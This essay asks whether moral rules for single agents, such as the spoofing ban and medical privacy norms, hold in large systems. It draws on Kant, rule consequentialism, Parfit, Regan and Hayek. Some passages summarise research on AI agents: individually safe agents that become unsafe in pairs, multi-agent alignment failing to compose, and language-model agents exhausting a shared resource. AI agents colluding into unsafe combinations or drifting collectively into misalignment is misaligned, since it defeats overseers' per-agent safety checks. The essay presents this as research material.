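# Do moral rules made for single agents hold in large socio-technical systems, and can this be tested?

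## What it means to test a moral rule on a large system

Many moral rules apply to a single agent or transaction. For example, traders must not deceive the people they deal with, and doctors must keep their patients' confidences. People usually defend such rules by pointing to those directly affected, such as a buyer who is misled or a patient whose private information is revealed. A *small-scale moral rule* is a requirement on one agent or one transaction that is justified by its effect on the parties directly involved.

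Trading and medical record-keeping now take place within *socio-technical systems*, which consist of people, organisations and machines whose actions depend on one another and on shared norms and infrastructure. Kudina and van de Poel (2024), in *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, adopt three building blocks from earlier philosophy of technology: technologies, human agents and institutions. They use "institutions" to mean legal or customary social rules, not organisations. For systems that include AI, they add artificial agents, which adapt to their surroundings without human help, and technical rules that regulate how those agents interact. In their example, a government agency uses an algorithm to look for welfare fraud. Fairness to claimants depends on the algorithm, but also on whether civil servants may depart from its advice and whether citizens can appeal.

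A rule that protects each buyer or patient may not protect the market or health service as a whole. Whether this can be tested is a separate question.

### Two rules

Two small-scale rules are used as running examples. The first is that a trading program must not place orders it intends to cancel. On an exchange, traders can see how much others are offering to buy or sell at each price. A large order that its owner plans to cancel makes demand look stronger than it is, and other traders adjust their prices in response. American law calls this *spoofing* and defines it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution".

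The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, interpreted the ban in *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013). A trader must intend to cancel to violate it, so recklessness is not enough. Traders may still cancel in good faith, for instance when an order has been only partly filled. A single instance can break the law. The ban covers programs through the people behind them. In *United States v. Coscia* (2017), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied it to a man who had commissioned a program to push prices up or down with large orders and cancel them if they risked being filled. Intent was easy to locate in that case because a person had ordered the cancelling, but it becomes harder to locate as trading agents act more on their own.

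The other rule is that medical information may be shared only as the norms of medical care allow. It comes from *contextual integrity*, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy as information flow that follows the norms of its social context. Those norms specify who may send what information about whom, to whom, and on what terms. For example, a family doctor may send test results to a specialist who is treating the patient, but not to the patient's employer. Like the spoofing ban, the rule applies to each act separately.

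### Three questions in one phrase

People who claim that such a rule "fails to scale" may mean any of three things.

*Composition* is the question of whether the whole system is acceptable when every part follows the rule. Suppose no trading program places orders that are meant to be cancelled. Prices might still collapse if thousands of these programs sell at once. Or suppose every transfer of medical data respects the norms of care. Someone who lawfully receives several individually harmless items might still work out a diagnosis that nobody disclosed.

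*Transfer* is the question of whether a finding from a small study stays true when the rule or measure covers a whole society. Suppose one hospital adopts a strict rule on medical data, and researchers find that its patients speak more openly to their doctors. During the study, every other hospital, insurer and data company carried on as before. If all hospitals adopt the rule, those surroundings change too, and the effect may grow, shrink or disappear.

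*Comprehension* is whether people can know enough about a system to tell if a rule works in it. In *Human-machine social systems*, Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) review research on markets, social media and online communities where people and programs interact. They argue that nobody can deduce the collective outcome from the behaviour of the people or the machines alone, and that it can differ fundamentally from a sum or average of their behaviour. Some of the reasons are indirect. People can behave differently when they merely suspect that a machine is present, and watching machines deal with each other can change how people treat one another.

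Whether a moral rule holds in a large system and whether anyone can show that it holds are questions that can have different answers. A rule might hold perfectly in a system so complicated that no one could ever establish this. Conversely, in the example of the twenty funds, further on, every detail of the system is known and the whole still goes wrong. A different rule might help there, but better knowledge would not.

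### What observation can settle

When people justify a rule by its effects, they rely on a factual claim about what following the rule produces or prevents, and on a standard for judging the result. The ban on spoofing, for example, relies on the claim that orders that traders place intending to cancel mislead other traders, and on the standard that a market is worse when traders mislead each other in this way.

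Observation can test the factual claim. Tsvetkova and colleagues report research in which spoofing algorithms made markets less efficient, which is evidence for the ban. But the data don't establish that efficiency is the right measure. Someone who cares mainly about small investors' losses would measure those instead and might reach a different verdict on the same market. The welfare algorithm raises the same difficulty. Kudina and van de Poel point out that several measures of fairness conflict, so an official has to decide which unfairness matters most before any measurement can show that the system is fair.

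Chopra and Singh (2018), in *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large*, define a system as ethical at a given time, relative to a set of values, if and only if its outcomes at that time align with those values. Two systems can therefore each count as ethical under their own values but not under the other's.

A test of a rule thus needs a standard from outside, and much becomes testable once someone supplies one. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) recommends studying system-level outcomes to check whether rules and governance produce what their makers intended. One of its examples is a prediction market, where traders bet on future events so that prices pool what they know. If the traders are AI agents that herd towards the earliest signals, observation can reveal the herding, but the standard that the market ought to pool information comes from the operator, who had that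 aim from the start. Observation can also give people reason to reconsider a standard, by showing that nobody can meet it or that meeting it ruins something else they value. Deciding what to give up still takes judgement.

Some people do not justify moral rules by their effects. Someone who believes that deceiving a trading partner is wrong whatever the consequences will not give up the ban on spoofing just because honest markets also crash. For that person, a crash among honest traders shows that the ban is not sufficient for a good market, not that the ban is mistaken. Even for a rule justified by its effects, a failure of composition by itself proves only that the rule is not sufficient, since it may still protect the parties to each trade.

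### From the parts to the whole

The *fallacy of composition* is inferring that a whole has a property because its parts have it. Danielsson (2023), in *Central banks as risk managers*, illustrates it with water: hydrogen is not wet, oxygen is not wet, therefore water is not wet. He uses the example against the belief that the financial system must be safe if every bank is prudent. According to the World Economic Forum's *How can we control systemic risk?* (2015), the latest crisis had shown that belief to be folly. A system of prudent banks may still be safe, but the prudence of each bank does not establish this. One would also have to look at how the banks affect each other.

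Some notation makes clear what one would have to look at. Number the agents 1 to *n*. Let *R* be the set of acts that the rule permits, and let *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ be the acts that the agents choose, one each. A full list of choices is a *profile*. Write *F*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) for the outcome that a profile produces in the system as a whole, and *G* for the set of acceptable outcomes. The rule composes if every profile of permitted acts gives an outcome in *G*:

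*F*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) ∈ *G* whenever *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ all belong to *R*.

*F* contains the facts about the system, and *G* contains the standard. The condition covers every permitted profile, even unlikely ones, so a single bad profile refutes composition. Confirming composition is much harder because each additional agent multiplies the number of profiles. If the rule leaves ten acts open to each of twenty agents, there are 10²⁰ profiles. An investigator who cannot check them all needs either a proof or a weaker claim, such as that the profiles likely to occur in practice turn out well.

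Computer scientists have given such proofs for simple systems. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, studied robots that share a floor but have different programmers. Tennenholtz (1998) describes a *social law* as restricting the available actions to a set of socially allowed ones, as *R* does here. The floor is a square grid, where *n* is now the number of squares along a side, and robots collide if they occupy the same square. The simplest law requires every robot to keep moving along one fixed, snake-like circuit through all the squares. The robots then never collide, even if they cannot sense each other, and each reaches any destination in a number of steps that grows no faster than *n*².

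That law composes, but a robot may have to travel round the whole grid to reach a nearby square, and its programmer has no route left to plan. Shoham and Tennenholtz also give a looser law for robots that can sense their neighbours, which prevents collisions and allows far more direct routes. They note that a ban on all movement would be a poor solution, so *G* has to include arriving as well as not colliding. Similarly, a ban on every cancellation would rule out spoofing completely, but it would also stop the good-faith cancellations that the CFTC protects. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that the general problem of finding good laws by computer is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves it quickly in all cases as the system grows.

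By contrast, a more recent paper, Franco and Gershenson's *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026), proves that safety is not *compositional*. A property of agents is compositional if a system has it whenever every agent in the system has it alone, and safety here means never running a program from some dangerous set. The proof uses two families of agents. An agent of type α only sends its partner a number fixed in advance. An agent of type β has its own number and runs a dangerous program if it receives exactly that number. Otherwise, it stops at once. Each of these agents is safe alone on every input, but a pair of one α and one β is unsafe exactly when their numbers match.

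So no list of approved agents can exactly separate safe pairs from unsafe ones. For example, suppose α₁ sends 1, α₂ sends 2, β₁ waits for 1 and β₂ waits for 2. The mismatched pairs, α₁ with β₂ and α₂ with β₁, are safe, so all four agents must be on the list. But then α₁ and β₁ are both approved, even though they are unsafe together.

The agents in this proof are contrived, and the proof does not show how often real agents would fail in this way. It also does not rule out a stricter list that approves only agents that would never run a dangerous program, whatever message they received. Every pair from that list is safe. However, the list excludes β₂ even where nobody would ever send it a 2, much as the robots on the circuit lose their short routes.

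Experiments on language models have begun to report failures of composition, mostly in terms of *alignment*, the match between an AI system's conduct and the values people want it to follow. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) concludes that alignment "does not compose by default". In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), all the agents were told to follow the same normative standards, yet changing the order of their roles greatly changed the result. *F* can evidently depend on the order in which agents act as well as on what they do. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) simulated the spread of opinions with nine language models and one hundred pairs of opposed opinions. Each agent tended both to follow the majority and to favour certain positions, and following the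 majority could lead a group into a misaligned state even when its members were individually aligned.

How much such results show about composition depends on whether every agent followed the rule, since composition concerns what happens when all of them do. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that alignment does not compose, but concedes that studies of this sort define alignment differently and that none establishes that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. Without that evidence, a bad collective result may come from agents that broke the rule, and better compliance might fix it.

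### Twenty funds and a falling price

In an invented example, twenty funds hold the same asset, and each follows a prudent rule of selling once the price has fallen by a set limit, to spare investors further losses. The most cautious fund has a limit of 1%, the next 2%, and so on up to 20%. Bad news then lowers the price by 1%.

The outcome depends on *coupling*, which is how strongly one agent's action changes the situation of the others. Here it is the fall in price that one fund's sale causes, in percentage points of the original price. If the coupling is 1, the 1% fund's sale takes the total fall to 2%. That is the next fund's limit, so it sells too and takes the fall to 3%, and so on until all twenty have sold and the price is down 21%. If the coupling is 0.5, the 1% fund's sale takes the fall to only 1.5%, which is below every other fund's limit, so no other fund sells. The rule and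 the news are the same in both cases, so the difference in outcome is due to the coupling.

| Coupling (points per sale) | Funds that sell | Final fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1.99% |
| 1 | 20 | 21% |

The jump in the last row occurs because the coupling, *c*, reaches 1. After *k* sales the fall is 1 + *kc*, and the next fund's limit is *k* + 1, so that fund sells only if *c* is at least 1. A researcher who measured this market at couplings of 0.5 and 0.9 and extrapolated would expect a fall of about 2% at a coupling of 1, and would be wrong by a factor of ten. A pilot study in which only the most cautious fund followed the rule would be just as misleading, because even at a coupling of 1 the price would fall by 2% and stop.

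The cascade also weakens the rule's justification, which was its effect on the parties directly involved, because that effect depends on what everyone else is doing. The fund with the 20% limit was willing to hold through a small loss, and without the others' sales it would have lost 1%. Because of those sales, it sells at a loss of 20%.

Whether the rule composes depends on how large a final fall is acceptable, which price data can't determine. Suppose a fall of 10% or less is acceptable. With a coupling of 0.5, the staggered limits easily meet this standard after a 1% shock. But if the rule lets each fund choose its own limit between 1% and 20%, all twenty could choose 1%. The same shock would then make them all sell, and the price would fall by 11%, so the rule does not compose at 0.5. If every fund sells after a 1% shock, the price falls by 1 + 20*c* percent, where *c* is the coupling.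 This is the worst case, so the rule composes only if the coupling is 0.45 or less. Larger shocks make the standard even harder to meet. With staggered limits and a coupling of 0.5, a 10% shock leads to a total fall of 19.5%.

Similarity among the funds therefore matters as well as coupling, and real banks are often similar. World Commerce Review's *The paradox of perfect supervision* describes how this works in banking. When a large shock comes, regulation obliges prudent institutions to reduce their risks, which means selling into a falling market. Most banks use the standard models of Basel III, the international rules on bank capital, so they find the same risks in the same assets and try to sell those assets at the same time. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* finds a related conflict that exists before any shock. A bank that spreads its investments lowers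 its own chance of failure, but the spread that suits each bank separately can differ from the one that best protects the system against many failures at once.

### The main positions

One view is that a sound moral rule already includes a test of scale, because it relies on *universalisation*, which means judging an act by asking what would happen if everyone in that position did it. Another is that large systems need rules of their own. Chopra and Singh defend this view by moving ethical assessment from the single agent to the system's norms and outcomes. A third view is that people cannot know enough about a large system to tell whether either kind of rule works in it. A fourth, close to that of Tsvetkova and colleagues and of *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, is that whether a rule holds depends on the rule and the system, and researchers have to find out by studying collective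 outcomes directly.

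## The view that a sound rule already contains a test of scale

On this view, justifying a moral rule requires asking what would happen if everyone followed it. That already covers the largest possible group, so large systems raise no separate question. If a rule later fails in a market or a health service, its justification was faulty. Immanuel Kant gave the best-known version of this view in the eighteenth century, and Brad Hooker has developed a modern one. They disagree about why deception is wrong, but both judge a single act by imagining everyone following the rule behind it.

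### Kant's test and Hooker's

Kant called the principle on which a person acts a *maxim*. His formula of universal law, from the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), allows people to act only on a maxim that they could also will as a law for everyone. Achieving the Dream's *Kantian Ethics (Main Concepts)* distinguishes two ways to fail this test. A maxim leads to a contradiction in conception if it could not work in a world where everyone acted on it, and to a contradiction in the will if such a world is possible but the person cannot consistently want it.

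A trader who spoofs has roughly the maxim "I will place orders I don't mean to fill whenever this moves the price my way". The trick works because other traders treat orders as signs of real demand. If everyone spoofed on this maxim, orders would no longer be signs of demand, so nobody would react to them and spoofing would gain nothing. A clinic employee who sells patients' secrets has the same problem, since patients would stop confiding if everyone with access to their secrets sold them. Neither result depends on the size of the market or clinic.

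*Rule consequentialism* is the theory that which rules are right depends only on how good their consequences are, and that those rules determine which acts are wrong. Hooker (2000) holds in *Ideal Code, Real World* that impartially justified rules are those whose general internalisation has at least as much expected value as that of any alternative. Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In the fuller formula given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003), an act is wrong if it breaks the code that would have the greatest expected value if the overwhelming majority of each new generation accepted it.

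Accepting a code has effects beyond compliance. It can reassure people, and someone has to teach it. Suppose a simple code would be worth *n* once people had accepted it and a more demanding one *n* + 5, but teaching them would reduce that value by 1 and 7 respectively. The simple code is then better overall, at *n* − 1 compared with *n* − 2.

A rule consequentialist would judge the spoofer by comparing codes for all traders. If allowing spoofing made prices less trustworthy, the better code would ban it, and the spoofer would have acted wrongly even if her one order harmed nobody. The same reasoning would forbid a nurse to tell a patient's employer about an illness, even if the nurse thought it would do slightly more good than harm. A code that allowed such disclosures would tempt people to find excuses, and patients would lose confidence in everyone who holds their records. The Stanford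 Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this argument about exceptions to the rule against stealing. The best code would also include a rule to prevent disaster, even by breaking other rules, so the nurse could still warn someone whom a patient planned to kill.

### Harms too small to notice

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains some of the best evidence for considering what everybody does together. In one case, a thousand torturers each have one victim and turn up that victim's machine by a thousand notches. No single notch makes a perceptible difference, but the victim ends in agony. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns up all thousand machines by one notch. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer has made anyone's pain perceptibly worse.

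Parfit concludes that the torturers still act wrongly. An act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody on its own. In his parallel case about benefits, each of a thousand people can pour a pint of water into a cart for a thousand thirsty, wounded men. One pint gives each man a thousandth of a pint, which he would not notice, but the donors should obviously pour.

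Every torturer using Parfit's new method obeys the rule "do not perceptibly harm anyone", but together they leave a thousand people in agony. This small-scale rule fails badly when everyone follows it. Anyone who asked what would happen if all the torturers pressed their buttons would have rejected the rule, so the case supports universalisation. It does not show that universalisation is right when others hold back. Parfit condemns each torturer because the others are also pressing their buttons, whereas a universaliser can condemn an act that nobody else will perform.

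### Two people and two buttons

That difference matters in a case from Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*. Two people, Whiff and Poof, each have a button. Neither can influence the other, and the total value of the result depends on who pushes:

| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff does not push** | 0 | 6 |

Suppose both are *act utilitarians*, who hold that the right act is the one with the best consequences in the circumstances, including what other people do. If neither pushes, each is acting rightly, because pushing alone would reduce the total from 6 to 0. Yet the total is 4 lower than if both had pushed. Both would also be acting rightly if they both pushed, so act utilitarianism allows the best result but does not guarantee it.

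J. L. Mackie argued that rational, well-meaning people who understood such a situation would reach the best outcome. Regan agrees that Whiff and Poof should obviously push, but he objects that common sense leads them to this answer and the act-utilitarian principle does not. If Poof fails to push, for whatever reason, the principle still requires Whiff not to push.

Universalisation selects the better pattern here, since 10 is more than 6. But if Poof doesn't push, a universalising Whiff pushes alone and gets 0, when not pushing would have given 6. In another of Regan's examples, the total is 3 if both push, 4 if exactly one does and 0 if neither does. Someone who asks what both should do will answer "push", which gives 3. To get 4, two people in identical positions have to act differently. Markets are somewhat like this, because somebody has to buy when others sell.

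Regan needs only two people to produce these failures, so a defender of universalisation can fairly say that size did not cause them. But size does make his remedy, *co-operative utilitarianism*, harder to use. It tells each person to co-operate with whoever else is co-operating to produce the best consequences possible, given how the non-co-operators behave. Whiff must first be willing to take part. He then works out who else is willing and understands the situation, and how the remaining people will behave. Finally, he identifies the best plan for the willing group and does his part. If Poof is willing, both push. If Poof is not, Whiff is a group of one and does not push.

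Regan proves that people who succeed in following such a procedure always achieve the best result they can as a group, however few or many they are. He also proves that no theory of the usual form, "do the act that …", can guarantee this.

The procedure requires people to know a good deal about one another. Suppose Poof wants to co-operate but wrongly thinks that Whiff is selfish and will not push. Poof then doesn't push, and Whiff can do no better than hold back too. A mistake about what Whiff believes about Poof, or about what Whiff believes Poof believes, could do the same damage. Regan thinks people can co-operate without settling an endless series of such beliefs, so long as they have correct beliefs about one another's motives and understanding and no false beliefs further up the series. They also don't have to predict one another's acts in detail, so long as each knows that the others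 will act on the conclusions they reach. Two friends can often manage this, but it would be much harder for thousands of traders who meet only through an exchange. Regan says his main concern is theory, not practice, and he allows for rules of thumb.

### Which description of the act?

Every act fits many descriptions, and the result of universalising it depends on which one is chosen. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of John using a new fishing hook on 17 July. The rule to universalise could be that everybody may use the hook, that everybody named John may use it, or that everybody may use it on 17 July. The paper leaves open how people choose among these rules. A spoofer could likewise describe her act as spoofing at 3.07 on one quiet Tuesday, which everyone could do without much harm to confidence in orders.

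A Kantian can reply that the maxim is the principle she really acts on. She would have spoofed at 3.08 if it had been profitable, so the time is not part of her maxim. Hooker can reply that a code full of such exceptions would be hard to teach and easy to abuse. Levine and colleagues address a different absurdity. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but being a dentist is not wrong. They propose that people universalise the freedom to act, not the act itself. Everyone already feels free to become a dentist, and few people want to.

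These replies deal with rigged descriptions, but honest descriptions can also conflict. In the earlier example of twenty funds, with a coupling of 0.5, the most cautious fund sells after a 1% fall. Its manager can truthfully say that she sold at the limit that suited her investors, or that she sold once the price had fallen by 1%. If every fund acts on the first description, the limits stay staggered and the fall stops at 1.5%. If every fund acts on the second, the price falls by 11%. Knowing how many funds would sell at 1% if they felt free to would settle which description to use, but only someone who knew the market could say.

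### When too few people comply

People can waste their efforts by following a rule that works only if nearly everyone follows it. In one of Regan's cases, each of a hundred people can either contribute to a shared benefit or produce 1 unit separately. The shared benefit is worth 110 units and requires at least sixty contributors.

| Contributors | Shared benefit | Produced separately | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
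| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 110 | 40 | 150 |
| 90 | 110 | 10 | 120 |
| 100 | 110 | 0 | 110 |

If the choice is between everyone contributing and nobody contributing, everyone should contribute, because the total would be 110 rather than 100. But if only fifty comply, the total is 50, half of what it would have been without the rule, and a fifty-first contributor would reduce it by another unit. Regan says that theories requiring each person to follow the ideal pattern whatever others do are "doomed by … unrealistic assumption of universal participation".

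Hooker instead tests a code at about 90% acceptance. In a world of perfect people, rules about punishment would have no use but would still take effort to teach, so the best code for such people would leave them out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 90% is a compromise, close enough to 100% to keep the ideal of a morality for everyone but low enough to leave a need for rules about wrongdoers. In Regan's case, ninety contributors produce 120, so the rule to contribute passes, though it would still do badly if only fifty people complied.

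Michael Ridge would instead assess rules at every level of acceptance. Hooker and Fletcher dispute this proposal in *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*. The choice can change whether a rule passes. If every number of contributors from 0 to 100 counts equally, the rule to contribute averages about 95 units, less than the 100 available without it. The rule therefore fails Ridge's test, at least before anyone adds other rules or the burdens of teaching.

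Holly Smith points out that the behaviour of the people who reject a code also matters. They cause much less trouble if they live by a very similar code than if they live by codes that often clash with it. Tobia argues in *Rule-Consequentialism's Assumptions* that partial acceptance is one instance of a broader problem, because the choice of an ideal code also depends on assumptions about teaching, enforcement and how closely the future will resemble the present. Some rule consequentialists now prefer to ask which code it would be best to teach to everyone. They don't have to assume in advance what percentage of people will accept the code, but they do have to estimate how well the teaching would work.

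The conditional rule "contribute if at least fifty-nine others will" avoids the waste. Under Regan's theory, the willing people would first have to count themselves. If there were only fifty, each would produce a separate unit, for a total of 100. If there were seventy, sixty of them would contribute, for a total of 150.

Some rules help even when only some people follow them. A trader who stops spoofing removes some false orders from the market whether or not other traders stop too. Partial compliance is most dangerous where a benefit or harm appears suddenly at a threshold.

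### Knowing what would happen

People who universalise have to predict a large-scale result. In the earlier notation, they need to know the outcome function *F*, at least for the profile in which everyone does the same thing. But in a large system, *F* is often unknown, and composition also depends on many other profiles.

A Kantian can answer that the test often requires very little knowledge. Anyone who understands why spoofing works can see that universal spoofing would defeat itself. This is a good answer for deception and for most betrayals of confidence. It is much weaker for the prudent funds, where a tiny difference in coupling decided whether one fund sold or all twenty did. A manager cannot tell which market the funds are in by reflecting on the maxim "sell to spare my investors further losses".

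Hooker's theory requires estimates based on the available evidence, not certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that the calculations will often be "impressionistic and imprecise", but says that people can make some informed judgements, as legislators often say they do. If two codes look equally good, the theory selects the one closer to conventional morality, because social changes regularly have unexpected effects, most of which seem to be bad. This is sensible advice about lying and stealing, but it helps less with automated trading, where there may be little conventional morality to follow. Some philosophers doubt that even rough estimates are possible, a worry known as cluelessness.

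### How ordinary people universalise

Levine and colleagues tested whether people really reason in this way. They concentrated on *threshold problems*, in which an act is harmless if a few people do it and harmful if many do. In their model, people compare a world in which nobody does the act with one in which everyone who wants to does it:

*P*(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp[τ(*U*(0) − *U*(*n*ᵢ)) + β])

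Here *n*ᵢ is the number of people who would act if they felt free to, and *U*(*n*) is the total welfare when *n* people act. The further *U*(*n*ᵢ) falls below *U*(0), the less likely someone is to call the act acceptable. τ sets how strongly this loss affects the judgement, and β sets which way people lean when *U*(0) and *U*(*n*ᵢ) are about equal.

The main experiment had about 600 participants, after the researchers excluded nearly 400 others who failed control questions. Participants read about twenty holidaymakers who fish in a lake. A new hook catches many more fish. It does no damage if fewer than three people use it, but the fish population collapses if more than seven do. John wants to use it and knows that nobody else will. When none of the others was interested in the hook, 76% of participants said that John could use it. When all nineteen others were interested but had held back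 out of concern for the lake, only 44% said so, although John's use would have been harmless in both versions.

Levine and colleagues also tested whether participants had simply inferred a norm against the hook from the others' restraint. They gave 250 people two versions in which everyone was interested in the hook but the others were committed to traditional fishing. John's act was accepted by 51% when there was a threshold for collapse and by 93% when there was none, so the norm could not explain the whole effect. In another experiment, John ran a tour boat and would lose nothing if the fish disappeared. Participants still objected more when many fishermen were interested, which suggests that they were thinking of everyone's welfare and not just John's.

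Most people did not show the pattern, however. In a further experiment, the researchers varied the number of people interested and the position of the threshold. Of the 350 people kept in the analysis, 55% always accepted John's act and 18% always rejected it. The other 27% changed their answers, mostly at the threshold, as the model predicts. The researchers also tested children aged four to eleven with a story about taking stones from a path. The children also accepted the act more often when nobody else wanted a stone, but 79% of those who heard both versions gave the same answer to each.

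This is good evidence that some people universalise when they face a threshold, but it doesn't show that they are right to do so. Regan's theory would not forbid John to use the hook, since nobody else will use it, and the people who condemn him do so because of a collapse that will not happen. The researchers also told participants roughly where the danger lay, so the experiments don't show how well people universalise when they have to discover the threshold for themselves.

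### Language models and a shared resource

Piatti and colleagues put similar dilemmas to language models in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). In their simulation, GovSim, five agents running on the same model share a resource, talk to one another and decide how much to take. They succeed if they do not exhaust it. All but the most powerful of these 2024 models failed to share sustainably, and even the best agent's survival rate was below 54%. Communication between the agents was key to success.

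The researchers thought agents might be failing because they could not foresee the long-term results of their choices, and proposed universalisation as a remedy. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) reports that the prompt agents read when choosing their harvest gave the sustainable limit and said that the resource would shrink the following month if everyone exceeded it.

This prompt supplies the part of the outcome function that the agents need. Suppose a lake holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains after the month's fishing doubles, up to 100. The five agents can take 50 tonnes between them, or 10 each, without reducing the stock. An agent that reads "10" no longer has to work out how the lake behaves. If it takes less, it may be universalising, or it may just be using the number. Researchers could tell these apart by giving some agents only the limit and others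 only the question "what if everybody does this?".

Later research on such simulations has also looked beyond each agent's reasoning. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) cites work on elected leaders, sanctions and reputation, and examines whether agents can change their own institutions as a shared resource collapses.

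## The view that large systems need rules of their own

Universalisation means keeping the rule for a single agent and imagining that everyone follows it. Other writers think that a large system needs different rules, or that someone has to judge the system itself. Some of their reasons concern how little strangers know about one another, others concern how harm arises, and one concerns risk.

### Hayek's two moral orders

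In *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), the economist Friedrich Hayek uses *extended order* to mean the worldwide cooperation among strangers that markets make possible. He thinks instincts such as solidarity and altruism suit the small bands in which people once lived. In his view, the extended order could grow only because people learned to restrain those instincts and follow abstract rules, such as those of property and contract. These rules apply to everyone alike and do not mention particular people or aims.

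Hayek argues that applying the rules of a small band to a wide civilisation would destroy it, and that applying the rules of the market within a family would crush the family. In his example of the first danger, people who answered every charitable appeal that reached them would neglect the work they do best and become tools of whichever groups were asking. On the second, the Fraser Institute's *The challenge of living successfully in modern society* (2014), a sympathetic account of Hayek, argues that parents who charged their children for meals and for nursing them through illness would remove everything that makes family life worthwhile.

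The two sets of rules differ mainly in how much people must know about each other to follow them. Sharing money fairly in a family requires detailed personal knowledge. As the Fraser Institute points out, you probably know whether your brother is poor because of bad luck, because he drinks, or because he chose low-paid work he enjoys. Nobody knows this about millions of strangers, but you can keep your promises to them and avoid stealing from them without knowing it.

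Prices supply much of the remaining information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friedrich Hayek* repeats his example of tin becoming scarce, either because someone has found a new use for it or because a source has failed. Buyers don't need to know which, because the higher price is enough to make them use less.

The ban on spoofing is a good example of an abstract rule, since a trader can obey it without knowing anything about the other traders. For Hayek, then, a large system needs some requirements on single transactions. He would defend them by the order they sustain, not by their effect on the parties to each trade. Rules that depend on knowing people personally are the ones that fail in a large society.

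One objection is that Hayek wavers over whether people should keep both moralities. In one passage he says we must learn to live in two sorts of world at once. Elsewhere he prefers to confine the word "morality" to the learned rules that restrain or suppress "natural morality", and he describes learned rules as gradually replacing innate responses. The passages are compatible if people restrain their instincts in the market and keep them at home. But many places are part market and part home. A nurse in a private care home looks after paying strangers who also want her affection, and telling her to keep both moralities does not help her decide which should govern her work.

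Hayek argues from history that groups with the right rules grew and prospered, so their rules spread, although few people understood why the rules worked. He admits that the rules are still open to criticism, partly because coercion has often interfered with their evolution, but he places the burden of proof on reformers. Econlib's *The Tradition of Spontaneous Order* notes that Carl Menger, an earlier economist in the same tradition, was more cautious and did not assume that rules nobody designed were better than rules people had made.

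Ignorance of a reform's effects is also a weaker argument against it than Hayek's followers suggest. The Fraser Institute says that nobody can trace the full effects of redistributing income in a large society, and concludes that some unexpected harm will follow. But people who cannot trace the effects cannot tell whether any harm would outweigh the benefits, and they cannot trace the full effects of leaving incomes alone either.

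### Harm without an obvious culprit

The philosopher Hans Jonas, in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, argued that traditional ethics dealt with acts whose effects were close to the agent in space and time. Modern technology lets people affect distant generations and the natural world as a whole. Jonas therefore proposed a new imperative to act so that the effects of one's action are compatible with the continuation of genuine human life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* cites him in discussing how technology complicates accounts of responsibility, which usually describe people whose acts have direct, well-defined consequences.

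Dale Jamieson (1992) applied a similar idea to the climate in *Ethics, Public Policy, and Global Warming*. According to an Oxford University Press guide for students, he argues that people need new ideas about responsibility, because familiar values focus on identifiable wrongdoers and easily traced harms, while global warming has no single perpetrator. He does not propose specific principles, because he thinks this requires reflection by whole communities. He does recommend paying more attention to the virtues and less to economic models of probable outcomes, which he thinks encourage apathy and hypocrisy.

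Calculation could encourage apathy. A driver who estimates the damage from her own car will get a figure close to zero, and can treat this as permission to keep driving as much as before. If she values moderation, she has a reason to drive less that does not depend on the figure. But she cannot work out from moderation alone how much driving is too much, and a country of moderate people could still emit too much if its electricity came from coal.

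Parfit's argument about the torturers suggests that Jamieson may have given up on the usual idea of harm too soon. By the same reasoning, the driver may be acting wrongly because of what all drivers do together, even though nobody can trace an injury to her car. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argues that even if people answered the hard ethical questions about climate change, they might still fail to act, because the problem makes them vulnerable to moral corruption. If he is right, better rules would solve only part of the problem.

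### When neutral acts add up

In *Distributed Morality in an Information Society* (2012), the philosopher Luciano Floridi argues that morally important results can come from acts that are each morally neutral or negligible. He calls this *distributed morality*. The agents may be people, programs or a mixture of both.

Floridi imagines one threshold for good and another for evil. An act that reaches neither makes no moral difference. A speeding driver often harms nobody because the road system can tolerate his recklessness. Floridi still calls him irresponsible, since he relies on a tolerance that would run out if too many people did the same. On the good side, the Co-operative Bank in Britain offered credit cards that gave a charity 25p for every £100 a customer spent, plus small sums when customers opened and used accounts. The Oxfam cards contributed £3 million between 1994 and 2007.

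Floridi argues that policy should combine possibly good acts until they make a difference and break up possibly bad ones so that they stay harmless. A rule for one agent cannot do this, because whether an act makes a difference depends on how many other acts accompany it.

However, most of his examples involve negligible acts, which are different from neutral ones. Each card payment did a small amount of good, and the total was the sum of these. When tiny harms add up in this way, a strict small-scale rule against doing any harm, however slight, would cover all of them. The earlier proof about pairs of programs describes a harder case, because even the strictest rule against programs that cause harm on their own would permit both members of a dangerous pair.

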